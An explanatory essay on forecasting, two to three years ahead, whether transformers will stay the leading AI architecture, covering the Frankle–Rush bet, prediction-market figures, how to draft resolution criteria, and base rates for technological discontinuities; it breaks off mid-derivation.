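# Forecasting AI two to three years ahead when the architecture may change

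## What can change in AI within three years, and how a forecast is stated

A short-range forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) is a statement about what AI systems will do, or how engineers will build them, by a date two or three years away. Anyone who orders computer chips, drafts a law or plans a research programme relies on such a forecast, even if they never state it. Forecasters usually extend a measured trend. But nearly all the recent measurements come from systems that share one design, the transformer, which dates from 2017. Engineers may change that design, the way they train it or the chips it runs on before the forecast date.

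### How present systems work

A neural network is a program made of many small calculating units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and passes on a result. A training algorithm sets the weights, which start out arbitrary. After the network produces an answer to an example, the algorithm nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the error smaller. The architecture is the plan of which units connect to which, and so of how information moves, and it stays fixed during training.

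Before the transformer, the standard architecture for text was the recurrent network. It reads one word at a time and carries a running summary, the hidden state, from each word to the next. Information from early words tends to fade along the way. Computing the state at word 500 requires the state at word 499, and so on back to the start, so engineers cannot spread the steps over many processors. Training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, as the tutorial *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains.

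Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the recurrence and kept attention, a mechanism that earlier translation systems had mostly used as an add-on. For each token (a word or a piece of one) the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

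$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are matrices containing the queries, keys and values of the whole text, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. When the model processes a pronoun, it can draw directly on a name hundreds of words back. During training, it can run the comparisons for all the tokens at the same time.

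The drawback is that attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the text quadruples the comparisons. Vaswani and colleagues estimate that an attention layer takes on the order of $n^2 d$ operations and a recurrent layer $n d^2$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $d$ the width of the network. The ratio is $n/d$, so attention needs less computation when the text has fewer tokens than the network's width. Their model had a width of 512 and translated sentences, which are usually shorter than that. At the same width, attention over a text of 100,000 tokens would take nearly 200 times as much computation as recurrence, which is a large part of why researchers keep looking for a replacement.

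A large language model is a large network, today almost always a transformer, trained to predict the next token of a text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of this training. In pretraining, developers run huge amounts of text and other data through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, people or a program score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. When problems have checkable answers, as in mathematics or coding, developers can do this at great length without human judges. This process produces reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer and so use more computing power for each query.

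### Four kinds of change

It helps to keep apart four things that could change in this picture.

- Engineers can put a new component inside the same architecture. Mixture-of-experts models, for instance, swap some of the transformer's layers for sets of parallel sub-networks of which only a few run for any one token, and Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, credit them with bringing models of a trillion weights within manageable cost.
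- They can adopt a new architecture, as they did when the transformer took over from recurrent networks in the years after 2017.
- They can adopt a new training method: reinforcement learning on checkable problems became "the de facto new major stage" in 2025, in the words of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which Willison (2025) reproduces.
- They can move to new computing hardware, as researchers did around 2012, when they took the training of neural networks from general-purpose processors to graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that manufacturers had developed for video games.

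The line between a modified transformer and a new architecture is not clear. A hybrid model, which keeps some attention layers and replaces the others with a mechanism that needs less computation, could be called either. Genewein and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, list even Mamba and S4, designs whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, among the "evolutions" of the present approach. But a forecaster who asks whether the leading model of 2029 will still be a transformer would have to count a Mamba model as a no.

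### Design and capability

A new design and a jump in what systems can do are different events. The transformer eventually led to both, which is why people confuse them, but it brought no general leap when it was published in 2017. Vaswani and colleagues tested it mainly on translation and measured BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine's translation overlaps with a human one. It scored 28.4 from English to German, where the best earlier system, a combination of several models, had 26.36. From English to French it scored 41.8 against 41.29. The two-point gain in German was large, since the two best earlier systems were only 0.06 apart. More strikingly, the French model took about a fiftieth of the runner-up's training computation. Still, the result in 2017 was a better and more efficient translation system. Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *The Transformer Paradigm*, regard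 the design as a real break in how networks process information, but they also grant that the original lacked the abilities of present systems, which came with later development and scaling.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the reverse case, in which performance jumped without a change in architecture. DeepSeek trained its existing transformer, DeepSeek-V3, further by reinforcement learning. It gave an experimental version, R1-Zero, no worked solutions to imitate. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). The company's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports 79.8% for the finished model and 39.2% for the released V3. The two starting scores differ because 15.6% is for the raw pretrained model and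 39.2% is for a version that had already gone through post-training. For somebody already using V3, the score therefore doubled, which is a smaller gain than the first pair of numbers suggests but still a large one.

Test scores can jump without a new method. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had almost the same architecture as GPT-2 but over a hundred times as many weights. Given a handful of examples, it could do tasks that GPT-2 mostly could not. Genewein and colleagues raise the possibility that some jumps are partly an effect of how the test is scored. Suppose a test gives credit only for a complete ten-step solution. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 11% of the problems ($0.8^{10}$). If its accuracy per step gradually improves to 95%, it solves about 60%.

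### What "paradigm" means

Writers on AI tend to call all of this a change of "paradigm", a term they take from the philosopher and historian of science Thomas Kuhn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he held that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles with methods that the whole field accepts. They ignore or explain away anomalies, which are results that don't fit, if they can. When enough troublesome anomalies accumulate, scientists lose confidence in the framework, and the field may adopt a rival one. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) called such episodes non-cumulative, since the new framework can't explain some of what the old one could.

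Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean both the whole set of commitments that a field shares and, more narrowly, a single admired piece of work that others take as their model. *Thomas Kuhn and Science Education* recounts that he later regretted his book's "excessive plasticity" and blamed it on how casually he had introduced the term.

AI writers use "paradigm shift" even more loosely. The language-processing researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) often understood the term differently from Kuhn. Published accounts also disagree on when the last shift happened. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025) dates it to the rise of deep neural networks about fifteen years earlier, which makes the transformer a development within that paradigm. Giunti and Garavaglia call the transformer itself a paradigm in a "limited but substantive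 Kuhnian sense", mainly the narrow sense of a piece of work that others copy. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats GPT-3 and other large pretrained systems as the sign of a new paradigm, on the ground that they turned AI from a set of special applications into a general-purpose technology. That criterion is about what people can do with the systems and has little to do with their design.

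One part of Kuhn's account does apply to machine learning. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) observes that researchers committed to one type of model work to apply it more widely, and that when it fails they may blame a shortage of data or computing power. If that is right, the confidence of people who build transformers, or of people who build something else, is weak evidence about whether transformers will last.

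A plainer definition works better for forecasting. A paradigm shift happens when a different architecture, training method or type of computing hardware displaces the leading one, and the forecaster specifies which of the three it is. A forecaster can then put a probability on the transformer losing its lead without knowing what will replace it, provided there is some record of how often such shifts happen. An insurer can likewise price fire cover without knowing which house will burn. This partly answers a common objection. Jensen and colleagues think that successors are often obvious only in retrospect, and Genewein and colleagues call predicting true paradigm shifts and their effects "near impossible". They are probably right about naming a wholly new design and predicting what it will do.

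### Probabilities, intervals and scores

A probability forecast gives the chance, from 0 to 1, that an event will happen by a set date. For a quantity, the forecaster gives a median, which the outcome is as likely to exceed as to fall below, and an interval around it. For example, a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A forecaster might give a median time horizon of 100 hours for some future date and an 80% interval from 10 to 1,000 hours, which leaves a 10% chance below the range and 10% above it. Each end of the interval is a factor of ten from the median because uncertainty about something that grows by multiplication is naturally expressed as a factor.

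A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the events she gives an 80% chance happen, and the same holds for other probabilities. One forecast isn't enough to judge this. Calibration alone also doesn't make forecasts very useful. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

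The Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, also rewards forecasts that tell one case from another. It is the squared gap between the probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$(p-o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. If the forecast is $p$ and the true chance is $q$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$, which is smallest when $p=q$, so exaggerating makes the expected score worse. If the true chance is 80%, a forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.16, and a forecast of 95% has one of about 0.18.

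The formula barely separates good forecasts of rare events from bad ones. If the true chance of a new architecture taking over is 10%, a forecast of 10% has an expected score of 0.09, and a forecast of 0% has an expected score of 0.10. With a difference that small, it would take a great many such questions to tell the two forecasters apart by their scores. If the takeover does happen, the forecast of 0% scores 1, the worst possible.

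### Why two to three years is its own problem

A forecaster looking six months ahead can rely mostly on what the laboratories are already training. Over ten years, small uncertainties about growth rates dominate the forecast. Suppose she knows only that some quantity grows between fivefold and twentyfold a year. Her high estimate is 4 times her low one after one year, 64 times after three, and about a million times after ten. A three-year forecast therefore has a wide range, but it still rules out many outcomes.

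Past trends are useful for forecasting AI two to three years ahead. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) starts from the premise that the time horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a period in which reasoning models arrived. The pace can change, however. METR, which made the measurements, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1*, its January 2026 revision. One likely reason such trends persist is that, according to Genewein and colleagues, efficiency gains have come largely from many small improvements that accumulate, and less from a few breakthroughs like the transformer.

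Physical supply and the pace of research also limit what can change within three years. Most of the chips that will run AI in two or three years are already in use, in production or in design. Given how long earlier ideas took to spread, an architecture that leads by then has very probably already appeared in a research paper. Supply can also shift forecast dates by years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* describes an illustrative scenario in which AI that completes month-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029 because computing power grows more slowly. The scenario assumes that AI does not sharply speed up its own research.

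Even so, three years is enough for one large change. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading systems could not reliably pass professional licensing exams or write working software from simple prompts when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but could three years later. From January 2025, improvements came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier ones had come mostly from larger models, more data and more computing power in the initial training. Genewein and colleagues add that the later training stages have started to use as much computation as pretraining, and even more. The architecture was still the transformer. Karpathy describes reinforcement learning as a stage added to the existing ones, so it is arguable whether it replaced anything. A forecaster who in 2022 had put 30% on "a paradigm shift by the end of 2025"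 would therefore have had no agreed way to score her forecast.

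## Writing a question about architecture that can be settled

By October 2022, the machine-learning researchers Jonathan Frankle of Harvard and Sasha Rush, of Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face, had a public bet on whether transformers would still dominate on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that they would, and Rush bet that some other architecture would have arisen. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* reproduces their proposition, which is that on that date a "Transformer-like model" will still be the state of the art (the best result so far) for most of the language tasks that have a benchmark (a standard test). This is much better than "a paradigm shift by the end of 2025", since it has a date and is about architecture alone, but forecasts of the outcome have still differed by more than thirty percentage points.

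Rush explained his side of the bet in an interview with Potts (2022), *Podcast episode*. He was interested in S4, a state-space model that was doing well on some tasks and that he thought was closer in spirit to a recurrent network than to a transformer. He had also been writing a talk on what had changed about transformers in five years, and had concluded, rather gloomily, that nothing important in the core structure had. Code from 2017 would still roughly work. He made the bet partly to ask whether that would hold for another five years.

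Rush told Potts, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." People who train very large models have to plan years ahead to collect the computing power and build the systems, and he guessed that they would not risk a major change of design even if somebody had found a better one. He also described a loop in which manufacturers build the transformer into their hardware because it works, which makes other designs harder to try. He called the wager as much a bet on the sociology of science as on language processing. If he is right, a win for Frankle would be weak evidence that the transformer is the best design available.

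As of October 2026, the wager has less than three months to run, and Frankle's side looks likely to win. Dubach's March 2026 article *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a survey by Fichtl and colleagues, who found no non-transformer among the top ten models on major benchmarks. New models could change that before January, and any such count depends on what one calls a transformer.

### The forecasts, and why they disagree

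Two websites have collected forecasts on the wager. Metaculus asks volunteers for probabilities and publishes a combined figure. Manifold runs markets in play money, where a "yes" share pays one unit if the event happens, so a price of 0.64 is a forecast of 64%. The users will_aldred and elifland wrote the Metaculus question on the wager, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (2024), which has never had more than about twenty forecasters. For comparison, Barnett's older Metaculus question, *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), asked about language modelling in December 2025. The numbers of participants are in brackets.

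| When | Wager, Metaculus | Wager, Manifold | December 2025 question, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 72% (13) | – | 85% (61) |
| January–February 2025 | 90% (16) | – | 87% (62) |
| About August 2025 | 92% | 56% (126) | 90% (65) |
| November 2025 | 98% (19) | – | 94% (66) |
| April 2026 | – | 64% (129) | closed |

In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Frankle's side 92%, while Manifold traders gave it 56%. The wording of the titles doesn't explain the gap. The Metaculus title uses "transformer models", which is narrower than the wager's "Transformer-like", so if the difference mattered, it should have made the Metaculus figure lower than Manifold's.

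The small number of forecasters explains some of the movement but not much of the gap. With 13 to 19 people, a few newcomers can shift the result a long way, and even when the combined forecast was 90%, about a quarter of the Metaculus forecasters were at 80% or below. But Barnett's question had more than three times as many forecasters, and through 2025 its forecast stayed within four points of the wager's. The groups probably overlap, so this is not a fully independent check. The last few percentage points look like noise. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 6% chance that transformers would have lost the lead by the next month, but only a 2% chance that they would have lost it by a date more than a year later. The two questions measure the lead differently, so these forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, but the difference between 94% and 98% is not reliable.

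Manifold's figure comes from more people but very little trading. Total volume rose from about 23,000 units of play money in August 2025 to about 25,000 in April 2026. The site offers each new user 1,000, so two new users could have accounted for all the trading in those eight months. Traders who are sure of the outcome also have little reason to tie up their play money until 2027 when they could bet on a market that resolves next week.

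One way to test this is to compare Barnett's question with Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, which had nearly the same deadline and whose written criteria lean heavily towards yes. A year before the deadline, Manifold traders had it at 68%, while Metaculus forecasters had Barnett's at about 87%. With a few weeks to go, the Manifold price had reached 97%. So play money doesn't prevent a confident price, but the traders seem to have got there late. The gap of almost 20 points a year out compares with 36 points on the wager in August 2025, so on this single comparison, play money and thin trading would account for roughly half of the wager's gap. If the wager's market follows the same pattern, its price should climb towards the end of 2026 without any news about architectures.

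Doubt about the criteria probably accounts for part of the rest. Traders on Manifold ask whether hybrid models count, and one complains that the wager's own page contains no details. Suppose a trader is 98% sure that Frankle would win on any ordinary reading, but sees a chance $c$ of a dispute over what counts, which could then go either way. Her forecast is

$$0.98\,(1-c)+0.5\,c$$

To bring this down to 64%, $c$ would have to be about 0.7. That is more doubt than a handful of puzzled comments suggests, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A long definition also doesn't guarantee a confident forecast. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* has a detailed and generous one, and stood at 63% in September 2025, although its deadline is a year later and only ten people had traded. The Metaculus figure, lowered to allow for noise, is probably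 the better guide to who will win the wager.

### What "Transformer-like" covers

According to a commenter on Manifold, Rush basically said that mixture-of-experts models count as transformers as long as the experts are transformers. Diffusion models are harder to classify. They refine noise into output over several passes, whereas an ordinary language model writes one token after another, but the network that does the refining may consist mostly of attention blocks. When Potts asked whether such a model would count as something new, Rush said he wasn't sure and would have to talk to Frankle. Potts pointed out that Rush could lose the bet just by being too generous.

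The most important doubtful case is the hybrid, which mixes attention with layers that need less compute. People who write questions for Manifold have picked incompatible rules for hybrids. A good test of these rules is to suppose that a model with the proportions of Nvidia's Nemotron-H became the best in the world. According to a trader on Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture*, blocks of the state-space design Mamba-2 replace 92% of the attention layers in Nemotron-H.

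- Under the criteria of the Manifold question about the end of 2027, it would be transformer-like, because recurrent layers are allowed in combination with self-attention.
- It would also leave the transformer dominant under Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?*, where hybrids expressly do not count as a loss.
- It would almost certainly not be a transformer under Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*. There, attention must do more than half of the work of moving information between tokens, measured by the number of parameters (weights) in the layers concerned.
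- Under the criteria of the Manifold question about a "significant advancement", it could count as a new architecture, since a "significant fusion" of a transformer with other components is enough. The model must also match ordinary transformers at most tasks and clearly beat them in some important respect.

In April 2026 traders gave a 15% chance that transformers would lose their dominance before 2028 and a 27% chance of a significant advancement by the end of 2026. The second probability is higher even though its deadline is earlier. This could be because the two markets treat hybrids differently, but it may also be chance, since one market had only six traders and the other twenty.

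Some people go further and argue that "Transformer-like" is so broad that the wager can hardly end in a no. Part of the argument is mathematical. Take the attention formula and leave out the softmax and the scaling. The output for token $t$ is then a sum over all the tokens up to that point, which one can regroup:

$$o_t=\sum_{s\le t}(q_t\cdot k_s)\,v_s=S_t\,q_t,\qquad S_t=S_{t-1}+v_t k_t^{T}$$

Here $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the query, key and value of a token. The sum in the middle is attention, because it compares the current token with every earlier one. The version on the right is a recurrent network, because it carries a summary $S_t$ of fixed size from token to token and never looks back. They give identical results. Engineers call this linear attention. Mamba-2 uses nearly the same update, except that it shrinks the old summary a little at each step:

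$$S_t=a_t\,S_{t-1}+v_t k_t^{T}$$

Dubach reports a general result by Albert Gu and Tri Dao that state-space models and attention are two ways of describing the same computation. This makes resolution criteria harder to draft. The Manifold question about the first AGI counts linear attention as attention but not Mamba, so the factor $a_t$ could decide how the question resolves.

The proposition is still falsifiable despite the algebra. Rush took his side of the bet with S4 in mind as an example of a qualitatively different architecture, so it would be strange if he and Frankle called a pure descendant of S4 a transformer. The bet would surely resolve no if attention had been completely replaced, while a hybrid in first place would lead to either a yes or a dispute. The 98% is therefore mostly a forecast that attention won't disappear from the best models by January 2027. A chip designer can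 learn almost nothing from it about whether those models will use attention in every layer or in one layer out of twelve.

### Drafting the criteria

Resolution criteria are the rules that decide whether a forecast came true. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, prediction-market traders have coined a rude word for someone who predicts events correctly but loses on a technicality. For a question about architecture, the criteria must cover six things.

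1. The kind of change. The writer says whether the question is about architecture, training method or hardware, and gives a rule for hybrids. It helps to try the rule on existing models before anyone forecasts. Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* originally required something "meaningfully different from a transformer" and also accepted diffusion models, which may be transformers inside. The later version has "an auto-regressive transformer", meaning one that writes token by token, and this removes the conflict.

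2. The measure of leadership. Good Judgment Open's *Will a Google large language model (LLM) be ranked first* (2025) is a model of precision. It specifies one public leaderboard (LMArena's Text Arena), the column to read and the time of day. The price of that precision is that the leaderboard ranks models by the votes of visitors, who may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one. Another possible measure is how much computing power a developer has risked on a design. Manifold's *Will a lab train a >=1e26 FLOP state space model* sets the bar at $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, which no one would spend on a side project.

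3. The threshold. In the wager it is "most" benchmarked tasks, but without a list of tasks there is no way to count. A writer who wants "most" has to name the benchmarks and say what happens if their owners retire one.

4. The date. "By 2027" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. The writer of the significant-advancement question changed it to "by end of year 2026".

5. The judge. Frankle and Rush have to agree between themselves. The author of the question about the end of 2027 is its sole judge, which is quick but asks forecasters to predict his opinion as well as the event. A named outsider is better. So is a rule for ties, like the one in the Manifold question about 2026: if the result is too close to call, transformers have kept the lead.

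6. Secrecy. A developer may release the best model in the world and not publish its architecture.

Criteria can satisfy all six requirements and still fail to capture the event they were written for. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus define a "crash" by the revenues of three prominent companies, because those figures are public and anyone can check them. One condition is that Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026. Marcus gives Remmelt about a 4% chance of winning, mostly because of possible accidents such as fraud or turmoil at one of the companies. Most of his 4% is therefore for events that neither of them would call a crash. A forecaster should estimate the chance of such a mismatch separately and report it next to the forecast.

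Question writers tend to give too little thought to how a question resolves when the design is secret, and that rule changes what the probability means. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the leading model has a new architecture, and a 50% chance that its developer discloses the design, whether or not it is new. If undisclosed models count as transformers, the right forecast is 10%. If the judge cancels the question when the design is secret, the right forecast is 20%. A reader who doesn't know the rule could be wrong by a factor of two.

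The question about the end of 2027 can't be settled until the developer publishes, which could take years. The first-AGI question falls back on the developer's description of the model, and a company may call its model "post-transformer" to help sell it. For closed models, cancelling the question after a fixed delay seems the least bad choice. Another solution is to ask about models with public weights, which anyone can inspect, although the best of these may not be the best overall.

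### Three versions of one claim

The claim "Transformers will be obsolete by 2029" meets almost none of the criteria for a question that can be settled. "Obsolete" might mean that the best model is no longer a pure transformer, that the best model no longer uses attention, or that engineers have mostly stopped building transformers. Each meaning requires a separate question, though the three questions can share some definitions.

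Let the date be 1 January 2029, at noon UTC. The leading model is the one ranked first on LMArena's Text Arena at that moment. If the leaderboard has closed, a judge named in advance picks the nearest substitute. A mixing layer is any layer that moves information between tokens. It counts as attention if it keeps separate keys and values for individual earlier tokens rather than folding them into a summary of fixed size. Under this rule, neither linear attention nor Mamba-2 counts as attention, so the factor $a_t$ no longer matters. The judge cancels the questions about the leading model if its developer has not disclosed enough by 1 July 2029 to settle them.

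- Minority: will attention make up less than half of the mixing layers in the leading model?
- Absence: will the leading model have no attention layers at all?
- Adoption: consider all the language models with more than 100 billion weights that developers release in 2028 with the weights public. Will attention make up less than half of the mixing layers in most of them?

| Situation on 1 January 2029 | Minority | Absence | Adoption |
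|---|---|---|---|
| The leader is a hybrid with one attention layer in eight; most public models are ordinary transformers | yes | no | no |
| The leader is an ordinary transformer; most public models are hybrids of that kind, because they are cheaper to run | no | no | yes |
| The leader has no attention; most public models are ordinary transformers | yes | yes | no |

A model without attention also has less than half attention, so a forecaster can quickly check her consistency by making sure her probability for absence doesn't exceed her probability for minority. Comparing the three probabilities can also resolve an argument. Somebody who insists that transformers will be obsolete by 2029 and somebody who finds this absurd might both answer 40% for minority, 3% for absence and 50% for adoption, in which case they disagree only about the word "obsolete".

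## Setting a base rate for abrupt change

Once a question has clear criteria, the forecaster needs a number to start from, usually the base rate, which is how often events of that kind have happened. For abrupt change, that could be how often measured progress in any technology has jumped ahead of its trend, or how often AI researchers have replaced a leading design. Replacements in AI are closer to what most forecasters want to know about, but there have been only a handful, while records of jumps cover centuries and dozens of technologies.

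### Leaps in the history of technology

The main search for sudden leaps is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group updated its results until 2020. It collected about ninety suggestions from sources including questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty for good examples, and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs (AI Impacts, 2019). For each case they studied, the researchers picked quantities with usable historical data, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day.

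They measured a jump by how many years early it came. If $x_1$ is the last value before the jump, $x_2$ the new value, $g$ the past growth per year and $\Delta t$ the time between the two values, the size of the jump in years is

$$D=\frac{x_2-x_1}{g}-\Delta t$$

Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units is 100 years' worth of progress at the old rate. Five of those years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. If past growth looked exponential, the researchers extrapolated an exponential curve instead of a straight line. They called a jump of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred years "large". A jump was also "robust" if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new value to be a real break.

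In 21 case studies the researchers examined 38 trends. Twenty of the trends had at least one substantial discontinuity, and 15 had a large one. But much of the older data is patchy, and only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
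- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile
- a ceramic that superconducts at over 90 kelvin

Whether something counts as a leap depends heavily on what one measures. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that the first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. The cable was a huge advance for short messages, but a letter of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The shape of the assumed trend matters too. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they were following a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date. The hyperbola fits the earlier warships better.

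AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The researchers chose trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so the 32% that had a large, robust one is probably well above the figure for trends picked at random. The bound is loose because they looked at some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps. On average, a trend had one large, robust jump per thousand years.

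That number is hard to apply to AI, because a ten-year jump is much larger when a quantity grows fast. If the time horizon of AI models doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, a factor of more than 100,000. A model that went overnight from one-hour tasks to hundred-hour tasks would upset every forecast in the field, but it would be less than four years early, too little to count as even a substantial discontinuity. So it isn't very reassuring that the study found no substantial jumps in its two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition. The image-recognition trend included AlexNet, which many AI researchers would name first as a paradigm shift because its success in 2012 began the rise of deep learning. Grace puts it only a few years ahead of the previous trend, which was itself just two years long.

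### A sample that nobody chose for its jumps

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had earlier studied jumps in ship size, tried to get around the selection problem. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. He read briefly about each and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big", or 24% of the technologies. He guessed that a third of these would survive a more thorough investigation, leaving 4 out of 50, or roughly 10%.

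He measured how long each technology had gone before its first big jump, starting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. The average was 88 years, so he put the chance at about 1% a year for a technology that jumps at all, and about 0.1% a year for technologies in general. The 0.1% figure matches the average that AI Impacts found, but this is partly luck, because his figure depends on his guess of one third and theirs includes very long stretches of ancient history. For AI, he raised the figures to a 30% chance of ever having a large, robust discontinuity and 2% a year if it does. He said this adjustment came from his experience as a forecaster, not from a principled method.

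One commenter on Sempere's estimate, who had worked on the earlier AI Impacts study, compared the two lists of technologies. Eight technologies were on both. Sempere had marked seven of them as plausibly big discontinuities, and the AI Impacts study had confirmed three, which suggests that his guess of one third was, if anything, slightly low. The commenter also worried that Sempere's list mixed broad fields such as robotics with narrow products such as condoms. A broad field may well contain a jump somewhere even if jumps in any one technology are rare. Sempere checked his data and found big discontinuities in 24% of both the broad and the narrow categories. This mostly answers the worry, although 50 technologies is a small sample to split in two.

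Another commenter thought the distinction between gradual and abrupt change was nearly useless, because with enough hindsight and archival work one can find some measure on which anything was gradual. Large ships may have improved steadily in Europe, but the change would hardly have seemed gradual to people in Tokugawa Japan or the Aztec empire. This is a fair criticism of studies that choose their measures afterwards. It applies less to a forecaster who names the quantity and the data source in advance.

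### From a count to a probability

To get from a past rate to a forecast, one needs a model of how events arrive. The simplest is a constant hazard rate $r$, meaning that the chance of an event in any short stretch of time is $r$ times its length, however long it has been since the last one. Divide the next $h$ years into $n$ equal pieces. The chance of no event in one piece is about $1-rh/n$, so the chance of no event in any of them is $(1-rh/n)^n$. As the pieces get shorter, this approaches $e^{-rh}$. The chance of at least one event is therefore

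$$P=1-e^{-rh}$$

Suppose a forecast covers the next two and a half years and is based on the 15 calendar years from 2012 to 2026. One forecaster might count three shifts: deep learning, the transformer and reasoning models. Her rate is $3/15=0.2$ a year, so the chance of another shift is $1-e^{-0.5}$, or 39%. Another forecaster, who counts only the transformer's replacement of recurrent networks, has a rate of $1/15$ a year and a chance of 15%. They agree about what happened but not about which changes count as shifts. Deep learning was a change of method and hardware, reasoning models came from a new stage of training, and only the transformer was a new architecture for language.

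| What the forecaster counts | Rate per year | Chance within 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three shifts | 0.2 | 39% |
| Any of the three, leaving out deep learning because it opens the period | 0.13 | 28% |
| A new leading architecture for language | 0.067 | 15% |
| A large, robust discontinuity, with Sempere's figures for AI | 0.02, with a 30% chance that AI has one at all | 1.5% |
| A large, robust discontinuity, at the average rate from AI Impacts | 0.001 | 0.25% |

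Any of these could be called "the chance of a paradigm shift in AI", but the highest is more than 150 times the lowest, so readers learn almost nothing from such a probability unless they also know its definition.

The 28% corrects for the bias that comes from starting the count at an event. People start in 2012 because deep learning took off then, so the period was certain to contain at least one event. If events arrive at a rate $r$ and the count starts at one of them, the expected number in $T$ years is $1+rT$. Dividing by $T$ gives $r+1/T$, which is too high by $1/T$. Over 15 years the error is 0.067 a year, as large as the whole rate for new architectures. The error is larger for shorter periods. Someone who starts in 2017 and counts the transformer finds one event in about nine years and a 24% chance of another within two and a half, although no new architecture has taken the lead since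 the transformer.

The 15% also refers to complete replacement. The transformer dropped recurrence altogether, so the figure best fits the question of whether the leading model in 2029 will have no attention layers. A hybrid that keeps a little attention would be a smaller step, and the count includes no example of a hybrid taking the lead. A forecaster should probably go above 15% on whether attention will make up less than half of the mixing layers.

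### What one or three events can support

With so few events, the rate is uncertain. Laplace's rule of succession is a traditional way to allow for this: after $S$ successes in $T$ trials, the chance of success in the next trial is $(S+1)/(T+2)$. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, show that when there are no natural trials, the rule's answer depends on the length chosen for a trial, which it shouldn't. Suppose a region has had no earthquakes for ten years. If a trial is a decade, the rule gives a chance of $2/3$ that the next decade will also be quiet. If a trial is a year, it gives $11/21$, or 52%.

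Their solution is to treat the rate, $\lambda$, as an unknown number with a gamma distribution. This is a family of curves over the positive numbers with two settings: a shape $k$, which acts like a number of events, and the length of time $T$ over which the forecaster observed them. Averaging the chance of no event, $e^{-\lambda h}$, over all the possible rates gives

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda h}\,\frac{T^k\lambda^{k-1}e^{-T\lambda}}{\Gamma(k)}\,d\lambda=\left(1+\frac{h}{T}\right)^{-k}$$

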